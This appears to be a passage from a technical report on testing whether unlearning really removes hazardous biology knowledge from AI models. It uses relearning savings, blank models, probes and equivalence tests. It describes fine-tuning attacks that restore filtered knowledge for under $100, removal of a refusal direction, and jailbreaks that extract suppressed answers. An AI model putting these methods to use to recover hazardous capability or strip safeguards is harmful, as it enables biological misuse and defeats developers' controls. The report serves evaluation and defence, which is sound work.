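Deeb and Roger hold some facts back to test whether training on part of the removed material brings back the rest. A tester can also teach the model all of the removed material again and record how much training this takes. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, even if they can no longer recall any of it. If an unlearned model does the same, its speed may reveal a trace of the material that direct questions miss.

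In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by relearning lists of nonsense syllables. His measure, which he called savings, is the share of the original learning time that a person is spared when relearning the same list. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated his main experiment with one person, who spent 70 hours on it, and got similar results.

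Another of Ebbinghaus’ experiments resembles a calibration curve. He went through some lists a fixed number of times one day, and the next day timed how long he needed to learn them completely. The times below come from *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* (Murre and Chessa, 2022).

| Repetitions the day before | Time to learn the lists | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,270 seconds | 0% |
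| 8 | 1,167 seconds | 8% |
| 32 | 863 seconds | 32% |
| 64 | 454 seconds | 64% |

In Ebbinghaus's memory experiments, the lists he had never seen serve as the blank, the baseline for measuring how much time earlier study saved. Each repetition of a set of lists took about 40 seconds and saved him about 13 seconds when he relearned them a day later, whether he had done eight repetitions or 64.

### Savings in a trained model

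For a model, the same measure is

savings = 1 − (cost for the tested model ÷ cost for a blank)

The cost is the number of steps, the amount of computation or the money needed to bring each model to the same target score with the same training. Savings of zero mean the tested model learns no faster than one that never had the knowledge.

Unlearning researchers already measure relearning time, which the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines as the number of passes through the removed data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. The survey treats a short time as a sign that information remains. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Anamnesis Index, which divides this time by the time needed by a model retrained without the data, so savings are one minus the index.

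Testers need a blank, a model that never had the capability, to judge whether a relearning time is short. Maiwald and colleagues trained a protein model with 650 million parameters on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned it on viral proteins. By the first check, at 500 steps, it had caught up with the unfiltered model on influenza A. A tester who didn't know about the filter could easily have concluded that the model already contained suppressed knowledge of influenza.

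Relearning speed also depends on the data. *UNO* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method for image generators, applies the same attack to unlearned models and a retrained model, then compares how often each produces the forgotten kind of image. The results differed sharply between datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model produced such images more often than the retrained one. The paper reports no comparison for the much larger ImageNet, because retraining a model from scratch would have cost too much.

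Siddiqui and colleagues worked with small image classifiers, so they could train blanks, which had never seen the forgotten pictures. When those pictures were unusual, fine-tuning on the retained pictures alone raised many unlearned classifiers from about 50% accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%, while a blank stayed at 50%. When they were typical, unlearned classifiers and blanks behaved alike, presumably because a classifier that has seen many aeroplanes can recognise another ordinary one. Comparing relearning with first-time learning therefore can't reveal a trace of something that a blank learns almost at once.

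Savings also depend on the target score. Murre and Chessa prove that savings are the same for every target if learning proceeds in a straight line, as it roughly did for Ebbinghaus, but models often learn quickly at first and then slow down. Suppose that every 500 steps of training halve a model's remaining distance to full knowledge, and that an unlearned model starts a tenth of the way there. This head start is worth 76 steps. The savings are 4.6% if the target is nine tenths of the way to full knowledge and 15% if it is halfway, so a lower target makes a small trace easier to detect. Psychologists also came to advise lower targets, because savings were unreliable when people had to recite a list perfectly, and a target of 80% or 50% correct helped.

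### Fine-tuning attacks on the Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by training them on the hazardous biology papers they had used to build their blocklist. They did the same to unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking, including a version strengthened by training against perturbed activations. Each attack made two passes through the papers, 305 million tokens in all, and ran for up to 10,000 steps. Two of the four attacks adjusted every weight, and the other two used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a much smaller set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

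O'Brien and colleagues describe the filtered models as more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards added after training, which other researchers had typically undone within a few hundred steps. The same experiment can measure savings if a filtered model is used as the blank. If a circuit-broken model reaches some score in a tenth of the steps that the filtered model needs, its savings are 90%. The tenfold figure is only a rough guide to savings, however, because it summarises overall resistance rather than the steps needed to reach one target score.

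O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the attacks with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

Harmless training can raise a blank's score. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. A tester who saw only the filtered model's gain might have mistaken it for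 the return of suppressed knowledge.

Training can raise a score without teaching the right facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, hoping that false beliefs would make the filtered models harder to attack. Training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores instead. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Some of the progress towards a target score may therefore not come from relearning.

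### What it costs to restore a filtered capability

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much computation recovery took, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. They fine-tuned each filtered protein model on the viral sequences missing from its training data, tested it at intervals, and counted it as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table covers models trained with their strictest filter. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The dollar figures assume that an Nvidia H100 processor costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed.

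| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Cost of that recovery | Predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | about $1–1.50 | under 0.15 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | about $14–15 | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs |

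Larger models learned more from each step, but they had so much more to regain that they needed more steps overall. The blank in a savings test therefore has to be the same size as the model under test.

The costs for hidden amino acids come from the slowest group to recover, unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. At 650 million parameters, recovery on viruses from official lists of dangerous pathogens took 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs, or about $4–6. For other viruses that infect humans, and for influenza A, it took at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about $2. The highest figure therefore overstates the cost of restoring knowledge of the viruses that worry people most.

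All of these are costs of learning for the first time, since the filtered models had never trained on the missing sequences. They provide the cost for the blank in the savings formula. The other cost, for relearning, would come from an unlearned protein model, which Maiwald and colleagues did not test.

### Ten thousand steps for under 100 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could reverse the filter on the *Deep Ignorance* models for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs and estimate that a single run that adjusts every weight takes close to 10 processor hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. A rough calculation supports this interpretation. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training 6.9 billion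 parameters on 305 million tokens takes 12.6 exaFLOPs, which would cost about $42 at the rates used for the protein models.

A model can resist relearning for 10,000 training steps and still be cheap to attack. The number of steps is useful for comparing methods. If 10,000 steps cost $50, a safeguard that lasts that long costs fifty times as much to undo as one that fails after 200 steps, which costs about $1. The dollar cost shows whether attackers can afford the attack, and hardly anyone with the skill to run it would find $50 an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more.

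They expect data to be the harder part. Collecting suitable papers could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The $100 estimate assumes that the attacker already has the papers, and it leaves out failed attempts. It also may not pay for a full recovery, because the two papers describe the result of 10,000 steps differently. Maiwald and colleagues treat that many steps as enough to restore the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as the longest attack their models resisted.

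If a filtered model can learn a dangerous capability with little training, that doesn't show that the filter left any knowledge behind, since even a model with no prior knowledge of the capability can learn it that easily. For a model that anyone can download, the developer has to report how much training the capability takes, as well as how much less that is than learning it for the first time.

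### Methods that slow down training itself

Slow relearning does not prove that a capability was removed either, because a developer can make a model hard to train. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which tests its method on image models, makes slow relearning an explicit goal of unlearning. If a developer has trained a model to relearn slowly, a long relearning time may show only that this training worked.

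In November 2026, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, described a way to do this for language models, called BECON. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on the loss, in steps proportional to the steepness of the slope. BECON flattens the slope for harmful text, so each step achieves little. It also makes the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest. For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable step size, theory guarantees that after t steps the squared distance to the best weights is at most

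(1 − 1/κ)ᵗ

times what it was at the start. With κ = 100, this guaranteed distance halves in 69 steps, and with κ = 10,000 it takes about 6,900. Actual training can be much faster than the guarantee, so a high condition number is not enough, and Nguyen and colleagues added the flattening for this reason. In one test, they fine-tuned a Llama model on data that was one fifth harmful, after which it gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

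They then tested BECON on unlearning, treating one copy of Zephyr-7B with the unlearning method NPO and another with both NPO and BECON. Both copies scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions. After three passes of fine-tuning on hazardous texts, the NPO-only model scored 51%, while the model with BECON still scored 26%. With 60 texts, the NPO-only model scored 63% and the model with BECON scored 36%. The untreated Zephyr-7B had scored 63.7% in Li and colleagues' tests, so the NPO-only model had recovered almost completely.

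Relearning speed alone can't show that BECON removed knowledge that NPO left in place. BECON's extra terms control how the loss responds to further training, but they don't require the knowledge to disappear. Nguyen and colleagues had no blank in this experiment, so the results can't show how much knowledge either model retained.

The resistance also weakens with further training. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues trained a protected Llama model on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. It gave harmful responses to 1% of test prompts after five passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. Raising the learning rate tenfold increased the figure from 1% to 48%. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. The test measured willingness to help more than knowledge, but it suggests that a tester who stops after a few passes at a low learning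 rate could be badly misled.

BECON slows learning mainly on the material it targets, so checking whether the model can still learn something harmless would not expose the problem. The protected model reached 93.5% on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, compared with 93.9% for the unprotected one. It did better at sorting news articles (88.5% against 84.1%) and slightly worse at school mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%).

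The right control is a blank, meaning a model that never learned the hazardous material, with the same defence as the model under test. If both learn hazardous biology equally slowly, the defence explains the delay, and there is no sign of leftover knowledge. If the tested model learns faster, it had kept some of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues built such a control when they applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, although they did so to test whether filtering and circuit breaking work better together. Circuit breaking made the filtered models at most slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, so it probably does little to slow new learning.

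A developer without a comparison model that never learned the removed material could teach the protected model two sets of facts, some that it used to know and some invented ones of the same kind and difficulty. If the model learned the old facts faster, that would suggest its earlier learning still helped. The invented facts must resemble the removed material closely enough that the defence slows the learning of both sets, and training must continue until the model learns them. If it learns neither set, the test provides no evidence about what it knew.

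### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester fine-tunes four models on the same biology papers and counts the steps until each answers 50% of a set of questions correctly.

| Model | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Unlearned model | 400 steps | 3,400 steps |

Without the defence, the savings are 1 − 400/2,000 = 80%, a clear sign that the unlearned model kept much of the knowledge. If the developer releases the version with the defence and the tester compares it with the ordinary blank, the savings are 1 − 3,400/2,000 = −70%. A negative result this large suggests that something is slowing the training, because a model with no trace of the knowledge should score about zero.

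Compared with the blank given the same defence, the unlearned model shows savings of 1 − 3,400/5,000 = 32%. The trace is visible again but looks smaller than before, even though the unlearned model still needs 1,600 fewer steps than the blank. The savings are lower because the defence in this example adds 3,000 steps to both models. If it had instead made every step two and a half times less effective, both step counts would have grown in proportion and the savings would have stayed at 80%. It is therefore worth reporting the difference in steps along with the savings ratio.

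### The precision needed to detect a 10% saving

Repeated runs of the same attack take different numbers of steps, partly because the order of the training texts varies. Let v be the standard deviation of the number of steps across runs, divided by the mean. If the tester runs the attack n times on the tested model and n times on the blank, the ratio of the two mean step counts has a relative standard error of about v√(2/n).

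Currie's factor of 3.29 allows for 5% false positives and 5% false negatives. It is easiest to apply to the logarithm of the ratio, which is zero if there are no savings and ln 0.9, or −0.105, if they are 10%. The condition for detecting savings of 10% is therefore

3.29 · v · √(2/n) ≤ 0.105

The relative standard error of the ratio can be at most 3.2%. If both learning curves are equally precise, the average cost from each can have a relative standard error of at most about 2.3%. The next table gives the number of runs this takes, with savings of 50% for comparison.

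| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per model for savings of 10% | Runs per model for savings of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 20 | 1 |
| 20% | 78 | 2 |
| 40% | 312 | 8 |

The smallest numbers apply only if the tester already knows the spread from earlier work, because one or two runs are too few to estimate it. O'Brien and colleagues made two runs of each kind of attack. With a spread of 10%, a tester making two runs per model could reliably detect only reductions of about 28% or more in the training needed. Maiwald and colleagues made single runs, so their results don't show how much the amount of training would vary with another seed.

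Infrequent tests during training add further uncertainty. Maiwald and colleagues tested most models every 500 steps but the largest only four times, so the compute it needed is known only to be between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs. If an unlearned model and a blank both recovered within that range, the savings could be as high as 42%, or the unlearned model could have been slower than the blank. To detect savings of 10%, a tester would need to measure at least every few per cent of the way to the target.

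Exam scores are also noisy. Suppose the blank in the worked example starts at 35% and gains 15 points steadily over its 2,000 steps. With 868 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 1.7 points, which corresponds to about 230 steps, or 11% of the total. Repeating the run with the same questions does not remove this error, though giving both models the same questions cancels part of it. Loss on hazardous text usually gives a smoother curve than exam scores, but many unlearning methods raise that loss directly. The unlearned model may then start so far behind the blank that the steps it needs to catch up hide any savings.

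## Traces of the knowledge inside the model

A relearning test changes the model and then gives it an exam. A developer who has the weights can also leave the model as it is and measure its activations or weights directly. This could reveal knowledge that never reaches the model's answers, and so lower the detection limit. But such measurements also pick up things other than knowledge, and their results can support three different conclusions:

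- Someone has altered the model.
- A tester can decode the removed information from the activations.
- The model can use the information to answer questions.

None of these conclusions guarantees the next.

### Linear probes and their blanks

A tester can train a linear probe on a model's activations without changing the model's weights. The probe multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, gives the model each question once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, and records the activations at the last token. It trains one probe per layer to tell the two cases apart and chooses the layer whose probe works best on a separate set of questions.

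Li and colleagues used a different version of the probe on WMDP, one that picks among the four answer options. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) adopts the same design, training the probe on half of the questions, testing it on the other half and counting 25% accuracy, the score expected from guessing, as successful removal. For biology, this leaves about 636 test questions. If a model without the knowledge scores 25%, the limit of detection is about 7.8% of the items, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary exam with all 1,273 questions. The probe is therefore more sensitive than the exam only if it reveals a larger share of the knowledge than the model's own answers do.

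A blank may also score well above 25%, because a probe can learn the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which every word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe has to memorise the tags. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

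| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The three probes look equally good until they are tested on random tags, which reveals how much the larger network can memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still recommends interpreting probe results this way. But *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and that a simple probe may fail only because the information is hard to access. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Results on the control task therefore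 depend on the model's activations as well as the probe.

For WMDP, a better blank than random labels is the same kind of probe, trained in the same way on a model that never had the knowledge, such as a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. Memorising random tags helped Hewitt and Liang's probes because the same words recur in new sentences, but each exam question appears only once. A probe trained on shuffled answers would therefore score about 25% on new questions, whichever model it was trained on, while one trained on the real answers could score much higher just by learning that the longest option is often right.

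### Information that the output layer ignores

A model's last layer turns its activations into a score for every possible next token. If a change in the activations raises all these scores equally, the probabilities stay the same. Information can therefore lie along a direction in the activations that has no effect on what the model writes. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) work this out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* They prove that the information about an answer that reaches the output is at most

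ε² · Var(μ)

where μ is the part of the activations that varies with the answer, and ε measures how unevenly a shift in that direction changes the token scores. When ε is zero, nothing reaches the output, but the activations can still hold any amount of information.

Being able to decode information from a model does not show that the model can use it. Hewitt and Liang made up random tags after ELMo had been trained. ELMo did not use these tags, yet a linear probe could recover 71% of them.

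To look for hidden answers, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer on the activations at each layer of an unlearned model. They used 80% of the questions about the forget set for training and the rest for testing. The new output layers generate answers as text, unlike a four-way probe. For example, a model treated with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party described in a news article, but a new output layer near the end of the model gave the correct year, 2005.

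RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions much further than NPO, which left it at 42.5%. But the new output layers recovered more hazardous content from the RMU model than from the NPO model. This is evidence that linear probes, on which RMU had done well, can miss a lot of hazardous knowledge.

The comparison included no model that had never seen the forget set, so it is harder to tell how much of the recovered content the model had retained. A new output layer for a seven-billion-parameter model has about 131 million weights, so it can learn a good deal by itself. The TOFU test has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. If questions about the same author appear in both the training and evaluation sets, what the new layer learns from one may help it answer another.

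Reisizadeh and colleagues also used a method called PARS to train models to resist these probes. On TOFU, the PARS model answered 13.0% of the forgotten questions correctly and the NPO model 18.6%. After 75 steps of relearning, both answered 20.4% correctly. PARS resisted relearning better on news articles, but the TOFU result suggests that information can become harder to probe without becoming harder to recover. A tester should therefore include probes that the developer did not train against.

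### Splitting information into unlearned and residual parts

In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compare how much a model's activations before and after unlearning reveal about whether a text belonged to the forget set. They count information found only in the original model as unlearned, and information found in both models as residual. To estimate this residual information, they train one linear probe on each model and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The better the probes perform under this restriction, the more residual information there is.

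The table gives the results for Llama 8B on TOFU. The last column, which is this report's own addition, sums the two parts.

| Method | Unlearned (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Retrained without the forget set | not reported | 0.002 | not applicable |

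The retrained model is a proper blank, and its score is close to zero. RMU's residue is 40 times as large, but values this small need an error estimate before anyone relies on them. By the audit's own equations, the two parts should add up to the information in the original model, so the total should be the same for every method that starts from that model. Instead it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, and that difference of 0.26 bits is more than three times RMU's whole residue. Goel and colleagues also report only one retrained model of each kind, which is too few to set a limit of blank.

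Models with more residual information tended to be easier to attack. Across three families of models, the amount of residual information had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning attacks, and 0.45 to 0.56 with the success of attacks that remove a direction in the activations linked to refusal. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data predicted attack success less well in every case, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.51.

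The residue is thus a useful warning sign, but a low value is not reassuring. RMU had the lowest residue in all three families, yet in the earlier relearning experiments on TOFU, fine-tuning brought back much of what it had hidden. Goel and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound, so the activations may hold more than it shows. The estimate also concerns which texts the developer removed, and a model could reveal that without revealing any answers. Goel and colleagues tested only knowledge that models had learned by fine-tuning.

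### The loss around reworded sentences

Some unlearning methods suppress only the wordings they train on. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that seemed to match a retrained model on those wordings. On new paraphrases of the forgotten facts, their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a blank, a model that had never learned the facts. This difference means a probability about 17 times as high. Testing several wordings can therefore reveal knowledge that testing only one would miss.

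In *REMIND* (Residual Memorization in Neighborhood Dynamics), Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson (2025) make 15 variants of each sentence by replacing some of its tokens with similar ones, then measure the model's loss on each variant. They summarise the results in 14 numbers, including the average loss, its spread and how steeply it changes. A classifier uses these numbers to sort sentences into those the model should have kept, those it should have forgotten and those it never saw. The loss tends to vary less around forgotten sentences than around the others.

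The classifier works much better in some cases than in others. For Llama-3-8B on WMDP, a simple version picked out the forgotten texts with an AUC of 0.98 after ELM and 0.95 after RMU. For Llama-2-7B treated with SimNPO, the AUC was only 0.58 on one TOFU test and 0.59 on passages from books, where 0.5 is chance.

Cohen and colleagues interpret the pattern as a trace of memorised text. The unlearning itself may equally have caused it, since a flat loss could result whether the method erased a fact or only hid it. They had no retrained models to distinguish these cases. WMDP also has no set of unseen texts, so they used its test set instead, and the classifier may have learned to recognise a different kind of text. Running the method on the original model would show how much of the separation existed before unlearning.

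REMIND needs no access to the weights but needs up to 1,000 labelled examples from each benchmark. An outside tester would have to get these labels from the developer.

### Signs that someone altered the model

TRIAGE, the framework that Ataee and Triantafillou used alongside their relearning tests, measures how unlearning changed a model's weights in relation to a subject. For each weight θᵢ, it takes the slope of the loss on a text, squares it and averages over many texts:

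Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

This is an estimate of the Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the loss. TRIAGE compares all these values before and after unlearning and reports the difference as a percentage for the forget set, for related material the model should keep, and for general text. It uses the pattern of the three shifts to put the model into one of four classes, illustrated here with Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. ATU (align-then-unlearn) is another unlearning method.

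| Class | Rule | Example | Forget set | Related | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | All three shifts below 1.5% | ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Partially localized | Forget set shifts more than related material | RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Collateral dominant | Related material shifts at least as much | DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% |
| Globally destructive | General text shifts at least 75% as much as the larger of the other two, and by more than 1% | Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% |

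A no-op classification is useful for rejecting a claim of removal. The three methods classified as no-ops on this model also barely changed its WMDP scores. The classification is more ambiguous on TOFU, where undoing a little fine-tuning may require hardly any change to the weights.

The other classes are weak evidence of what knowledge is left. Ataee and Triantafillou state that a large shift may reflect removal, suppression or a change in how the model expresses the knowledge. Larger shifts even tended to go with more recovery after relearning. The class can also depend on the model. RMU was classed as a no-op on Qwen3-32B and as collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, RMU's margin of one percentage point is smaller than the 1.19-point uncertainty in the shift for related material.

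Unlearning can also be detected from the outside. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell models unlearned with RMU and NPO from the originals. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even on prompts unrelated to the forget set, and the clearest traces were in the activations just before the output layer. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker may be able to infer what a developer targeted even if no knowledge about it can be retrieved.

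Neither kind of trace means that removal has failed. Someone might discover that a developer had removed the founding year of the World Health Organization without being able to tell whether it was 1948 or 1949. By Deeb and Roger's definition, that removal would be complete.

Comparing a model with retrained ones doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten image classifiers without one class of pictures. They compared other classifiers' activations with those of the ten, using a similarity score that is 1 when two models represent the same pictures in matching ways. On the forgotten class, another retrained classifier scored 0.800 on average, the original classifier scored 0.580, and a classifier treated with a method called Amnesiac scored only 0.087. The Amnesiac classifier can hardly contain more information about the forgotten pictures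 than the original did, so its low score must largely reflect disruption.

### Knowledge that a probe misses

Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks can still extract hazardous answers from them. A probe uses only the activations that a particular prompt produces, and RMU's noise may keep the information from reaching the layer the tester examines. The weights can still contain the information, and another prompt may bring it into the activations. A negative probe result is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, particularly for methods that scramble activations.

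A small project on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct tried to tell suppression from removal more directly, by changing each model's activations or weights and retesting it. The original model had scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. The unlearned models might still have known the answers but refused to give them. Only one of the six, treated with a variant of RMU, had a direction in its activations that clearly controlled refusal. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not improve the biology score. Any improvement was unlikely to exceed 1.4 points.

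Another direction, the average difference between the original and the unlearned model's activations on text from the forget set, worked much better. Removing it raised the RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, a gain of about 330 questions, while removing random directions had no such effect. One averaged direction is very unlikely to have supplied that many answers, so most of the knowledge behind them was probably still in the weights. Fine-tuning the RMU model on school mathematics raised its score even more, to 69.5%.

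The results were less clear for other methods. Removing the direction did not restore the score of a model treated with gradient difference. Its score rose from 26.4% to 54.1% after the mathematics training, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so it had probably regained its general ability to answer exam questions. An NPO model gained about 30 points when the direction was removed but wrote incoherent text. Even for RMU, the written reasoning supported only 40% of a small sample of newly correct answers. The project provides good evidence that knowledge was suppressed in some models, but without a filtered model as a blank, it cannot show that knowledge was removed from the others.

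### Which measurements could lower the detection limit

Probes and loss on paraphrases are the best candidates because both can measure information about the answers. Loss also avoids the noise from guessing. TRIAGE and classifiers that recognise unlearned models are less promising for this purpose because they measure changes to the model, but they are more useful for deciding which models need further tests.

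None of the studies of these measurements provides a calibration curve for hazardous knowledge. A tester could make one by training the same probe on models with known doses of the hazardous material. These should include models in which an unlearning method has hidden the knowledge, because a probe that detects a 1% dose in an ordinary model may detect nothing in one treated with RMU.

A reliable limit also requires more blanks than most studies have. If a tester counts any score above the highest of n blanks as a detection, another blank has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding that limit. With Yong and colleagues' ten retrained models as the blanks, this false-positive rate would be about 9%. Lowering it to 5% takes 19 blanks, unless the tester assumes a particular shape for the distribution of blank scores.

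## Stating a clean result as a bound

If a developer finds no significant difference between a treated model and a blank, the two may be alike, or the test may be too coarse to detect a difference. Suppose a treated model scores 36.5% on the 868 robust WMDP biology questions, where the blank, the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, scores 34.7%. The 1.8-point difference is not significant, with a standard error of 2.3 points. But its 90% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to +5.6 points, and the unfiltered model scores only 8.5 points above the blank. If scores rise in proportion to knowledge, the treated model could still have about two thirds of the knowledge that filtering removes.

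A shorter test makes a significant difference less likely, which gives developers an incentive to test less. With 157 questions, a model would have to score 8.8 points above the blank for the difference to be significant. Even the unfiltered model, which trained on all the hazardous text, would show no significant difference from the blank slightly more than half the time.

### Equivalence testing

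Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The developer has to show that any difference is small, and a vague result counts as a failure. The usual method, two one-sided tests, works as follows:

1. Before collecting any data, the developer chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would be tolerable.
2. The tester measures the difference d between the model and the blank, along with its standard error SE.
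3. The first test rules out a true difference of +δ or more if (δ − d)/SE is greater than 1.645.
4. The second test rules out a true difference of −δ or less if (d + δ)/SE is greater than 1.645.
5. If both tests succeed, the tester can call the models equivalent within ±δ, with at most a 5% chance of doing so wrongly.

The test gives the same result as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −δ and +δ. The developer has to choose the margin δ before seeing the results, because almost any result would pass if the margin were chosen afterwards to fit it.

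Maiwald and colleagues used this method to check that filtering viral proteins had not harmed their models in other ways. They compared the loss of filtered and unfiltered models on 3,000 non-viral proteins, using a margin of ±0.02 nats. A change of 0.02 nats corresponds to a change of about 2% in the probability that a model typically gives the correct amino acid. The observed changes were no larger than 0.008 nats, and the tests ruled out a change as large as the margin with p-values below 3 × 10⁻¹².

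That is strong evidence of preserved ability, but it doesn't show whether the filter removed knowledge of viruses. To claim removal, a developer would have to run the same two tests on the forget set and compare the treated model with a blank. The test against +δ then puts an upper bound on how much knowledge could remain. The test against −δ checks that the model does not score far below the blank, since such a low score would suggest damage or scrambled answers.

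A margin that suits another purpose can be too wide for a removal claim, where it has to be small compared with the gap between the blank and a model that has the knowledge. In the smallest protein model, with 8 million parameters, removing all viruses from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by only 0.006 nats. With a margin of ±0.02 nats, a developer who had removed nothing could still show that the model matched the blank.

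The margin δ also can't be smaller than the test's limit of detection, which is 3.29 standard errors of the difference. With a smaller δ, a model with no residual knowledge would pass the test against +δ less than 95% of the time. For the 868 robust questions, the limit is 7.5 points, or 88% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. To show reliably that a model retains less than 10% of the gap, a tester would need about 68,000 questions, or half as many if comparing the models question by question removes half the variance.

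### The level of knowledge that matters for harm

A detection limit describes a test, not how much knowledge an attacker would need. That amount, called the harm level here, depends on the attacker's skill, other sources of help, and how much harm people are willing to risk. The table compares a detection limit of 7% of exam items with three hypothetical situations.

| Harm level | What a clean result supports |
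|---|---|
| 30% of items | The model's knowledge is below the harm level |
| 3% of items | No safety claim, since the model could know twice the harmful amount |
| Unknown | An upper bound on knowledge, but no safety claim |

If the harm level is 30%, the result supports a safety claim only if the bound is below 30% by some margin, because the harm level is itself an estimate. If expert estimates range from 10% to 50%, the developer should use 10%. Weak elicitation can also eliminate the margin. If the test draws out only a fifth of the model's capability, the real bound is five times the measured one, or about 35%, which is above the harm level. If anyone can download the model, the developer has to compare the harm level with the model's capability after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

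With a harm level of 3%, the developer could look for a more sensitive test, though that may not be feasible for very rare kinds of harm. Kaur recommends that a developer in this position state that clean results can't certify the model, and name the other evidence behind the decision to release it.

The harm level is usually unknown, both for WMDP and for tests of protein models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for anyone to download in August 2025, show how a developer can try to estimate it. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It uses comparisons with human experts as indicators of that capability.

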